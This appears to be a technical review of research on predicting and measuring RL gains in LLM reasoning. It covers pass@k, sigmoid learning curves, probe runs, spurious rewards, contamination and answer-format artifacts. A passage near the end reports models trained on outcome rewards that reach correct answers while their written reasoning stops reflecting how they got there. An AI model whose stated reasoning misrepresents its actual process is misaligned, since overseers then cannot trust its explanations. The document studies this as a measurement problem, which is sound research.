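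Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH. The MATH comparison included the larger model and the one with extra mathematics in its pretraining. The researchers suggest pass@k as a lightweight way to check whether RL is likely to be worthwhile.

As with loss, part of this relation exists only because more pretraining raises both numbers. Starting high also isn't the same as gaining a lot, as their larger model's results on MATH show.

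Pass@k is more dependable than a probe run in one way, because sampling many attempts carries no risk of a failed training run. On the earliest checkpoints, some of Bansal and colleagues' runs failed to improve while others that differed only in the random seed succeeded. A developer who did a single probe run on such a checkpoint might get an unlucky seed and conclude that the checkpoint had little latent capability.

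Pass@k may also explain some surprising results from probe runs, such as Mao and colleagues' two checkpoints, which had equal scores before RL but very different scores after it. A checkpoint that solves every problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@64 of 73%. One that solves 4% of the problems half the time and never solves the rest has the same pass@1, but its pass@64 is only 4%. If the two checkpoints differed in this way, a few dozen attempts per problem would have shown it with much less compute than RL.

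### Which problems will improve?

A benchmark average can be easy to predict even when results on individual problems are not. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) asked whether anything measurable before training can predict which problems a model will get better at. The study used 18 trained models, most of them published RL checkpoints from different research groups. Eight started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

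Only the second of these is a base model. The first had already learned from long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so it had picked up much of what direct RL would have to develop. Two of the eight models derived from it learned from another trained model rather than from RL rewards.

Duan sampled each starting model up to 256 times per problem and each trained model 64 times. Duan then analyzed the competition problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of its attempts. For each problem, Duan measured how much each run raised the success rate.

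A poor prediction can mean that the predictor is bad or that the outcome is mostly chance. To tell these apart, Duan estimated a ceiling, the highest correlation that any predictor can be expected to reach. The method splits the runs into two halves, averages the gains within each half, and calculates the correlation r between the two sets of averages. The reliability of the average over all the runs is then R = 2r / (1 + r), and the ceiling is √R. If r is 0.68, for example, R is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.90. A predictor with correlation ρ explains ρ²/R of the predictable variance.

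The ceiling came out at about 0.9 for both starting models. So runs by different groups, with different algorithms and training data, largely agreed on which hard problems improved. This also held for problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions. The measurements available before training did much worse:

| | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of gain with the starting model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
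| Correlation of gain with a larger model's success rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Highest correlation to be expected | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Share of predictable variance in gains explained | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Share of predictable variance in final accuracy explained | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The last two rows use whichever single signal or combination did best. Duan also tried several measures of how probable a correct solution was under the starting model, including the probability of its least likely step. Combining all the signals worked no better than using the best one alone. For both models, the best single signal was how often a larger model from the same family solved the problem, which isn't a property of the starting model.

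The starting model's own success rate explains only about 4% of the predictable variance in one case and 10% in the other. This is partly because Duan chose problems with success rates between almost zero and 10%, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Across a whole benchmark, with easy and hard problems together, success rates would predict final accuracy much better.

### One RL run predicts another

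An existing trained checkpoint predicted gains better than signals from the starting model did. Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from those of a single checkpoint from a different project. The correlation averaged 0.52 for the distilled model and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-Math, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best signal from the starting model. The checkpoint was the better predictor in 17 of the 18 cases.

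Some of this advantage comes from shared error. Both runs' gains are calculated by subtracting the same estimate of the starting model's success rate, so an error in that estimate shifts both gains in the same direction. When Duan estimated the rate from separate samples for each run, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still above the 0.28 and 0.16 for the best signal from the starting model.

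This is the best evidence so far that running RL reveals something about a model that is hard to learn beforehand. But the evidence is indirect for probe runs, because Duan's checkpoints came from finished training projects, and a brief run might not have had time to improve on the same problems.

A single run also measures gains on individual problems imprecisely. Only about a third of the variation in its gains (28% for the distilled model and 36% for Qwen2.5-Math) was shared with other runs. Sampling noise accounted for another 5% to 7%, and the rest was specific to that run. A developer would need several runs to identify which problems a checkpoint can learn, but fewer to estimate the average gain.

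Gains also differed between the two starting models. On 152 problems that both sometimes solved, the correlation between their average gains was just 0.25. So which problems a model improves on depends heavily on the model, not only on how hard the problems are. Duan didn't test successive checkpoints from one pretraining run. If neighbouring checkpoints improve on the same problems, a developer could run RL on one and apply the result to the next, but if they differ as much as Duan's two models, each would need its own RL run.

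Duan's results and the chess law are consistent because they concern different quantities. Shen and colleagues predicted average scores over 554 puzzles, where variation between individual puzzles largely cancels out. They also predicted the final score, which Duan found about twice as predictable as the gain. A probe run's score is also a final score averaged over many problems, which is the kind of result that measurements that need little compute predict best.

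A direct test would take many checkpoints, measure loss and pass@k on each, give each a short direct-RL run, and then train them all for much longer. The short run would be worth doing if adding its score to loss and pass@k clearly improved predictions of the final result. None of these studies did this. Shen and colleagues had loss measurements and long runs, but they applied SFT first. Bansal and colleagues had pass@k scores and used direct RL, but they had no separate short runs.

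### Predicting RL on a new task

Existing RL runs may also make some new ones unnecessary. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) predict what RL on a new reward would produce by combining models already trained with RL on other rewards. All the models must share a starting point. For each possible next token, the method takes the starting model's log-probability and adds a weighted sum of the changes the earlier runs made to it. A small set of scored answers is enough to set the weights.

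In one test, Hamidieh and colleagues trained one model to answer MATH problems correctly and another to control the length of its answers. Combining the two models closely predicted the accuracy and length of answers from models trained on mixtures of the two rewards. For an unfamiliar reward, the developer first checks how well the changes from the earlier runs can account for the new scores. If they can't, the developer has to train on the new reward.

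This could reduce the number of tasks on which a developer has to run RL for a given checkpoint. The developer would still have to run RL on each new checkpoint, because the combined models must all come from the same checkpoint.

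## Does a short run predict what a long one would reach?

A short run is a reasonable guide to which of two checkpoints will do better after a long one, provided both get the same training and both have clearly started to improve. It doesn't reliably show how good either could become. Researchers have predicted the second half of an RL run quite accurately from the first half, but a short run covers far less than half of a long one. Even 500 steps would be under 5% of the R1-Zero run.

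### The shape of a learning curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on studying how scores rise during RL. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, after some SFT, and tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the scores followed an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

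R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the score after compute C, and R₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

A model can learn quickly and still have a low ceiling. Suppose two models start at 10% with B = 2, and we count steps instead of compute. The fast model has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 100 steps, while the slow model has a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint of 800 steps.

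| Steps | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 11% |
| 500 | 48% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 53% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 78% |

After 100 steps the fast model leads by 19 points, but it finishes 28 points behind.

Khatri and colleagues saw this kind of crossing in real runs. When they let the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000, the ceiling rose from 61% to 64.5%, but the midpoint moved from about 2,500 GPU-hours to about 11,300. According to the fitted curves, the run with short attempts had made half of its eventual gain by 2,500 hours, while the run with long attempts had made only about 6% of its own. Larger batches had a similar effect.

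These runs differed in their settings, whereas a probe run uses the same settings for every checkpoint. That removes one cause of crossing, but the shared settings may still favour one checkpoint over another. For example, a tight length limit could hold back a checkpoint that tends to reason at length.

### How far ahead the curve can be predicted

Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of several runs and used it to predict the next 8,000. They also predicted a 100,000-hour run from its first 50,000 hours, and a 45,000-hour run of a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, from its first 16,000. The predictions closely matched the results. Three runs with identical settings gave ceilings within about 2 points of each other.

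These fits all came from runs much longer than a probe run. At the pace of the standard runs, 8,000 GPU-hours is roughly 5,000 steps. The fits also normally excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 1,000 steps, because early scores could level off too soon or otherwise depart from the curve. A 500-step probe run would therefore end before the fitted portion normally begins.

The predictions also worked only for stable training methods. A version of GRPO broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many attempts hit the length limit. A sigmoid can only rise towards its ceiling, so it can't predict a collapse.

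Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested predictions on runs closer in length to a probe run. They trained for 200 steps, in some cases applying RL directly to Qwen3-14B-Base. They could predict mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but programming and planning scores less reliably. A sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute each explained more than 99% of the variation in the data. Only the sigmoid has a ceiling, so even a fit this close is no evidence of where the ceiling lies.

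### Why early scores can't fix the ceiling

The formula explains why. While C is far below C_mid, it reduces to approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B

The ceiling A and the midpoint C_mid affect the early part of the curve only through the ratio (A − R₀) / C_mid^B. Doubling the eventual gain, A − R₀, and moving the midpoint later by enough to keep this ratio fixed leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

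The slow model in the table, which has a ceiling of 80%, scores 14.1% after 200 steps. A third model, with a ceiling of 45% and a midpoint of 566 steps, scores 13.9% at the same point. A test with one attempt at each of 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.6 points at that level, which is too large to distinguish the two models, even though the slow model will eventually score 35 points higher.

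Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines to their chess runs because most of the runs ended before the curve flattened. Only the runs of their 20-million-parameter model contained enough information to fit the full curve. In those runs, lower pretraining loss went with a higher ceiling.

The slope of such a line doesn't determine the ceiling either, because it depends on both the size of the eventual gain and the speed of learning. At the midpoint of a sigmoid, the slope is about 0.58 × (A − R₀) × B per tenfold increase in compute. A model that will gain 40 points with B = 1 therefore has the same midpoint slope, about 23 points per tenfold increase, as one that will gain 20 points with B = 2.

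Even a long run can give a badly wrong ceiling if researchers fit the wrong kind of curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining loss, to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run. It predicted a ceiling of 100%, or 74% when they left out the first 5,000 hours. A sigmoid gave 64.5% both times, close to where the run actually levelled off.

### The ceiling also depends on the training

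A production run gives some idea of how much a model may improve after the point where a probe run stops. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, describes RL on a model that had not previously been trained on written reasoning traces, which makes it a useful comparison for direct RL. The model's scores in mathematics and programming rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training, over many thousands of steps.

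On a line like that, going from step 1,000 to step 10,000 adds as much as going from step 100 to step 1,000. A developer who stopped at step 100 would miss both gains. But this is one developer's account of a successful run. Microsoft attributes the continued gains partly to its training recipe, its infrastructure and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The finished model scored 97% on AIME 2025, so it has almost no room left to improve on that test.

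Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling of their 8-billion-parameter model from 52% to 61% by computing its final layer with greater numerical precision, with the same starting model. So even a run long enough to level off measures a checkpoint's ceiling under only one training method, and another method may take the same checkpoint further.

### When nothing happens for hundreds of steps

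In some runs, the score doesn't start to rise until long after a short run would have ended. Sun, Cao and colleagues studied this in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), using puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write the sorting program in a language the researchers had invented, so it couldn't have seen solutions in pretraining. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

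RL that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress because every attempt earned zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but the model still produced almost no complete solutions. After they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

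The number of useful groups grows with the success rate, which helps explain the delay. Each step used 48 problems, with a group of 16 attempts at each. If the model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, fewer than one group per step contains a success on average. At 1%, about 7 groups do, and at 10%, about 39.

A 200-step probe run with the complete-solution reward would have ended in the flat stretch. Measuring pass@k after the run could help show whether the model was making progress. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.9% is hard to see in pass@1, but it raises pass@64 from about 6% to about 44%.

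Sun and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model and chose tasks that it couldn't do at all. Long delays before scores rise are less likely on ordinary mathematics when the model already solves some of the problems. Khatri and colleagues saw scores rise quickly from the start, almost in a straight line for about the first 1,000 steps. A flat curve is therefore least informative about a checkpoint when the task is far beyond what it can already do.

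### Starting ahead and finishing behind

A high score before RL can mislead, much as a high score early in the run can. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) gave copies of the same models different SFT, then the same RL, and compared their scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. They trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU-hours.

Models that scored higher before RL often scored higher after it, but there were clear exceptions. Training for up to eight epochs on the same SFT examples gave higher scores before RL than training for two, but lower scores after it. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly during SFT but led to a lower final score than training on a random selection. In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score before RL explained only 43% of the variation in the score after it.

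Kang and colleagues also warn against stopping RL early to pick the best model, because the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest. They cite earlier work on NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 for this claim and did not test it themselves. They did test whether other measurements taken before RL predict the final ranking better than pass@1 does. The table gives rank correlations with the final scores.

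| Model | What varied in SFT | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | amount and repetition | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | amount and repetition | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | choice of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | choice of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Kang and colleagues measured this loss on held-out reasoning examples from the SFT data, not on pretraining text. It rose when a model overfitted from training on the same examples too many times, and those models later gained less from RL. They didn't use the loss to compare models trained on different sets of examples, because it would also have reflected how closely each set resembled the held-out examples.

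Pass@64 did well in every case, so probe runs have a high standard to meet. But these models differed only in their SFT, and they had all been instruction-tuned before it. Pass@64 may rank pretraining checkpoints less well if they differ in behaviors such as backtracking, which RL can make more common.

This method can rank the models without any RL, but it needs some RL to predict their actual scores. Kang and colleagues suggest running RL on a few of the models and fitting a line that relates the early measurement to the final score. A developer could do the same with a probe run by training a few checkpoints for much longer and checking how well the short-run scores predict the long-run ones.

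### Brief training as a measure of learnability

*Beyond Solvability* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses a brief run as a probe, but to compare training problems rather than checkpoints. The run is meant to estimate each problem's learnability, which is how much a model's success on it would improve with further training.

Zhou and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B on 2,048 mathematics problems, going through the set 20 times. Among problems with similar success rates at the start, the model steadily improved on some, made no progress on others, and got worse at a few. They then trained a fresh copy on only 512 of the problems and tested it on all 2,048. With 64 problems per step, the second run took about 160 steps instead of 640.

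The short run ranked the problems in nearly the same order as the late part of the full run, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Some of that agreement is expected because problems that are easy at the start usually stay easy, so Zhou and colleagues also compared groups of problems with matching success rates before training. Among the hardest problems, two groups started at about 0.15%, but one had improved more in the short run. Training on that group brought the model to 43.4% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.8% for the other group.

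This is good evidence that brief training can reveal something the starting success rate doesn't, but success rates this low are hard to measure. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) finds that labels such as "unlearnable" are unreliable for hard problems, and that retesting the same checkpoint reproduces much of the disagreement between labels. Two problems with no successes in 16 attempts may still have different success rates, and more sampling from the starting checkpoint might have revealed some of what the probe run found.

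Zhou and colleagues define learnability for a particular model, algorithm, reward, set of data and amount of training. Estimates from one model were somewhat useful for another, especially within the same family, but fresh estimates worked best. The full run was only four times as long as the short one, so their agreement is no evidence about a run fifty times longer.

Repeating the run makes the ranking of problems more reliable. When Duan used earlier runs to predict which problems a new run on the distilled Qwen model would improve, the correlation was 0.54 with one run, 0.62 with two and 0.66 with four. Using seven raised it only to 0.67.

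### Ranking checkpoints

The early ranking of checkpoints from one pretraining run has a good chance of lasting, because the chess checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher and improved faster. Khatri and colleagues' larger model also had the higher ceiling, and it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

The two checkpoints' learning curves are more likely to cross if the pretraining data changed between them. A checkpoint that has just seen many short worked solutions may improve quickly, while one that has learned to reason at length may start slowly and go further. Testing both at several points during the run helps to detect this. If the trailing checkpoint is closing the gap, the developer should extend both runs before ranking them. If either curve is still flat, the run gives little basis for a ranking.

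The score after a short run also sets a minimum for what the checkpoint can reach with training, apart from sampling error, because the trained model has already reached it. It doesn't set a maximum, so if a checkpoint solves 40% of the test problems after 200 steps and is still improving, its developer can't rule out 80% with more training.

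## When does the result of a run mislead?

The result of a run misleads when the score rises sharply even though the model has become little better at the task, or stays flat even though the model has the skill.

Errors in the starting score matter less for probe runs than for most other uses of RL, because checkpoints are compared by their scores after training. If a bad prompt lowers a base model's starting score by 20 points and RL recovers them, the gain looks 20 points too large, but the final score is right. But other errors, such as testing on problems the model saw in pretraining, inflate the final score.

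### The same answer in a different place

A base model may end a solution with "The correct answer is B" and, after RL, put the B in a box instead. A scoring program that reads only boxed answers will give credit only after RL, even though the answer is the same.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much the apparent gain from RL depends on where models write their answers. Lyu tested four pairs of base and RL-trained models with about 7 billion parameters, three of them from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, on questions from three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. Lyu scored the same outputs twice, first with programs copied from public code and then with a single program that accepts an answer either in a box or in the text. The average gain from RL was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the single program. About 82% of the apparent gain therefore came from where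 the models wrote their answers.

Among the outputs in which Lyu's program found an answer, 26.6% of those from base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% of those from RL-trained models. When the prompt asked for a box, the share of the gain due to format fell only slightly, to 79%. To check for errors in the new program, Lyu also had other language models read a sample of the outputs, which gave a share of 77%.

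Answer format doesn't inflate the measured gain on every test or model. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and the RL-trained models already put nearly all their answers in boxes, so programs that read the last box measured the gain correctly. In a pair of base and RL-trained models with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. Because the effect varies, a tester can't apply a standard correction, but rescoring saved outputs takes very little computing and no new training.

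Some base models also fail to finish their answers. Duan found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B tended to gain more on the hard problems where more of its original attempts had ended without a final answer (a correlation of 0.26). Duan therefore based the main analysis on the 249 of 395 problems where at most a quarter of the attempts lacked a final answer.

### A poor starting prompt

Liu and colleagues found that the template alone can greatly change a base model's starting score. Even a model's official template can lower it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) tested two Qwen base models on MATH-500 with and without Qwen's chat template, which presents the question as part of a conversation. Both models did much worse with the template, probably because they had never been trained on conversations in that form.

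When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL using a template, its score rose to roughly what the untrained model scored without the template. They conclude from this comparison that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 64.4%, about half the gain from 300 steps of RL with correct rewards. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when every model gets the same prompt. It is better to try several prompts on each model and use the best, as Bansal and colleagues did when they chose the number of demonstrations.

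Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers with official or standardised scores for the same base models, and found that the papers' scores were often lower. They argue that RL should at least beat prompting with a few examples, which requires no training. Some of the official scores used examples where the papers used none, so the scores aren't always directly comparable. But beating prompting with a few examples is still a reasonable minimum standard for a claim that RL improved a model's reasoning.

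### Rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues showed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve even when the rewards are random or wrong. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only what earned a reward.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | matching the true answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | matching the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
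| Wrong answer | matching a common answer that was wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 points |
| Format | putting anything in an answer box | 13.8 points |

Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to Python code. Before RL, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%.

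Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by rewarding every answer that contained the word "python", right or wrong. The model was soon using code in over 99% of its answers, and its score rose by at least as much as with the Python prompt. When they combined the format reward with a ban on Python, the format reward stopped helping. So even the 13.8 points in the last row of the table don't come only from learning to put answers in a box.

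Random rewards can favour some methods over others, even though the advantages average zero and the pushes up and down should cancel. Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's limit on probability changes upsets this balance. With a limit of 20% and several updates from each batch of attempts, rewards stop raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20%, but penalties can still lower it. Once it has fallen by 20%, penalties stop lowering it, but rewards can still raise it. A token that starts at 90% can fall to the lower limit of 72% but can never reach the upper limit of 108%, so the limit can only push it upwards. A token that starts at 1% can reach both limits, so it can be pushed either way. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to do.

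When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, code use and accuracy no longer rose steadily, though some runs still improved or got worse by chance. Researchers still dispute the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes two alternative explanations. One is that the model had seen the test problems. The other, drawn from work that includes *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), is that the limit has too small an effect to explain the rise, and that stronger models withstand random rewards better because fewer of their wrong answers get rewarded by accident.

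The simplest control is to repeat the run on another model. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and random rewards made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse. Testing on newer problems also helps. On AIME 2025, written after the models' training data ended, rewards that didn't use true answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage.

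### Random rewards as a measurement

A gain from random rewards can still be a valid result in a probe run. If the model already had a good method but used it too rarely, the run has detected latent capability. It would then be wrong to conclude that the model learned the method from the rewards.

Mao and colleagues propose random-reward RL as a probe. Rewarding correct answers could teach the model the task as well as reveal a skill it already has, but random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. At the end of OLMo-2-7B's main pretraining stage, random rewards raised the arithmetic score by only 4.3 points on average, although rewards for correct answers had produced a very large gain. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised the score by 26.8 points.

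Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on the same saved answers with the same random rewards to test whether the later checkpoint had gained more only because it wrote better answers. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. On answers written by the later checkpoint, the later one gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. The later checkpoint had evidently become easier to improve for reasons other than the quality of its answers.

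Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. Practice at responding as if to a mathematics problem was apparently enough to bring out some of the skill, even with no problem to solve.

However, random rewards are too erratic to replace correct ones. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change in score ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. In an experiment by Clay and colleagues, 400 steps of training with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems cut an OLMo 3 model's GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge score hardly changed. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics scores when the training problems were similarly narrow, but gave little or no benefit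 on 10,000 varied prompts.

A run with random rewards is a useful control. If a checkpoint improves much more with correct rewards than with random ones, as the OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of main pretraining did, then information about correctness contributed to the improvement. If it improves about as much with random rewards, almost any training on that kind of prompt would have produced a similar improvement.

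### Test problems seen in pretraining

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of MATH-500. They gave it the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

A model could complete some competition problems by guessing, because they often use stock phrases. As a control, the models were also tested on problems released after them. Given the first 60% of each of these problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none and answered 2.0% correctly, about the same as Llama. Longer fragments make guessing easier. Qwen can't have seen the AIME 2025 problems, but when given 80% of each one, it completed 5 of 30 exactly, and Llama completed 3. With 60%, neither completed any. A tester should therefore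 use fragments short enough that guessing fails on new problems.

Memorisation can inflate the starting score, the gain and the final score. The gain rises if RL leads the model to recall memorised solutions that it was failing to use. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen with random or wrong rewards and found that its answers before and after RL were more alike on MATH-500 than on new problems, which fits this explanation.

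Wu and colleagues also ran RL on arithmetic expressions that a program had generated after Qwen's release. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the earlier gains from random rewards.

That conclusion is too strong for random rewards in general, because Mao and colleagues also generated their test problems and still saw large gains in some runs. But OLMo-2's mid-training data included problems in the same style, so familiarity with the type of problem may have helped. Long calculations with awkward decimals also test a different skill from competition mathematics, since a model could reason well about geometry and still be unable to do them.

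Contamination can look like progress across a series of checkpoints. A later checkpoint has been trained on more text, which is more likely to include the test problems, so its score after RL may be higher for that reason alone. Developers who control their own data can search it for the test problems. Anyone else can repeat the completion test on every checkpoint or generate new problems.

### Learning from one problem

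*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that RL on a single problem could match RL on thousands. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment, training on one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 points for the full training set.

Training on one problem can't teach a model enough mathematics to solve a quarter more of a varied test. The original study concludes that the ability was already in the base model and that practice brought it out. Lyu notes that in the same research, rewarding only the answer format recovered most of the gain. Much of what the model learned may therefore have been how to present an answer.

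Shao and colleagues tried one-problem RL on ten models and found that it worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on Llama or OLMo. It could be an efficient way to look for latent skill in a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but failure on another model is weak evidence that the skill is missing. Training a second copy of the model on one problem also provides a control for an ordinary run. If the copy does nearly as well, the variety of the full training set contributed little, and the gain probably came from skills or habits the model already had.

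### Right answers without useful reasoning

A model can learn to answer correctly while writing reasoning that has little to do with the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. Its experiments started from instruction-tuned models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, so the results may differ for base models.

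Their first measure tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives to its eventual answer. They then compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If a model gives its final answer a probability of 95% before it reasons and 96% afterward, CIR is close to zero.

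The second measure tests whether the reasoning is enough to reach the answer. Yu and colleagues delete any statement of the answer from the reasoning and show the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. If GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, they count the reasoning as sufficient.

After RL, the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second fell on 17. For example, on a task of transforming a grid of numbers, accuracy could improve while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids.

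As a control, Yu and colleagues trained another copy of the model to answer without reasoning. This copy scored about 5 points higher than the one trained to reason on tasks where both measures were low, but 18 points lower on tasks where at least one measure was high.

The scores on the first kind of task are accurate, since the model did learn to give correct answers. But a developer would be wrong to take them as evidence of step-by-step reasoning, and might then expect similar scores on longer problems that the model can't answer immediately.

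Yu and colleagues also found that the direct method could limit a model's accuracy. On eight tasks where both measures were near zero, RL alone levelled off at about 30% accuracy. Fine-tuning the model on up to 512 examples of good reasoning before RL raised this to roughly 50–63%. Someone judging a model by an ordinary run can therefore credit it with reasoning that it isn't using and also underestimate what it could achieve by using it.

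### When the run hides a skill

A run most often misses a skill because the model almost never earns a reward. In nearly every group, all the attempts fail, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. In an example from Clay and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved a single AIME problem in 3.9% of attempts. RL that rewarded only the final answer raised this rate to 10.2%. When another model gave partial credit for five intermediate steps, the rate rose to 92.2%.

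The first result makes the model look almost incapable of solving the problem. But the second doesn't reliably measure latent skill either, because the partial credit revealed which steps belonged to a known solution. Adding easier problems reveals less about the solution. If the model then improves on hard problems for which it received no hints, that is stronger evidence of latent skill.

Unsuitable settings can have the same effect as rare rewards. A strict length limit cuts off correct solutions before they reach an answer. Lyu couldn't score one small Qwen base model because almost all its outputs ran to the 2,048-token limit. Before concluding that a checkpoint lacks a skill, a tester should count how many attempts were cut off, how many repeated themselves, and how many groups contained both right and wrong answers.

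A model can also lose the variety of attempts that RL needs. Suppose only one approach to a problem works, and the model tries it 5% of the time. A group of 32 attempts will include it 81% of the time. If earlier training concentrates the model's attempts on its most common approach, and the working one falls to 0.1%, only 3% of groups will include it. The model's average pass@1 may hardly change, or may even rise because of gains on other problems.

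*Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the one with the best score before RL often didn't reach the best score after it. Checkpoints with the most varied outputs did better. Li and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens, and by how much its answers to the same prompt overlap in wording. They tested these measures only during SFT, but both take little computing and could also flag a pretraining checkpoint that has seen too many similar worked solutions.

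### Two seeds, two conclusions

Sometimes the random seed alone determines whether a run succeeds or fails, because it affects things like the order of the problems and which attempts the model samples. Bansal and colleagues report two runs from their checkpoint at 4 billion tokens that differed only in seed and had nearly identical training rewards throughout. On GSM8K, one improved greatly in both pass@1 and pass@32, while the other barely improved in pass@1 and got worse in pass@32.

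The failure was visible in the reward on held-out problems but not in the training reward. Partway through, the two runs' held-out rewards diverged, and the unsuccessful run reached only about 10%, which is the reward for format alone. Memorising the training answers could explain this, since the settings allowed ten passes over the training problems, but so could other failures.

Mao and colleagues saw a similar split with random rewards. Of eight runs on the checkpoint just after the start of mid-training, four finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and these four accounted for most of the average gain. If runs succeed half the time, single runs on two identical checkpoints will give opposite results half the time. A developer who compares an earlier and a later checkpoint with one run each could easily mistake such a chance difference for an effect of the pretraining between them.

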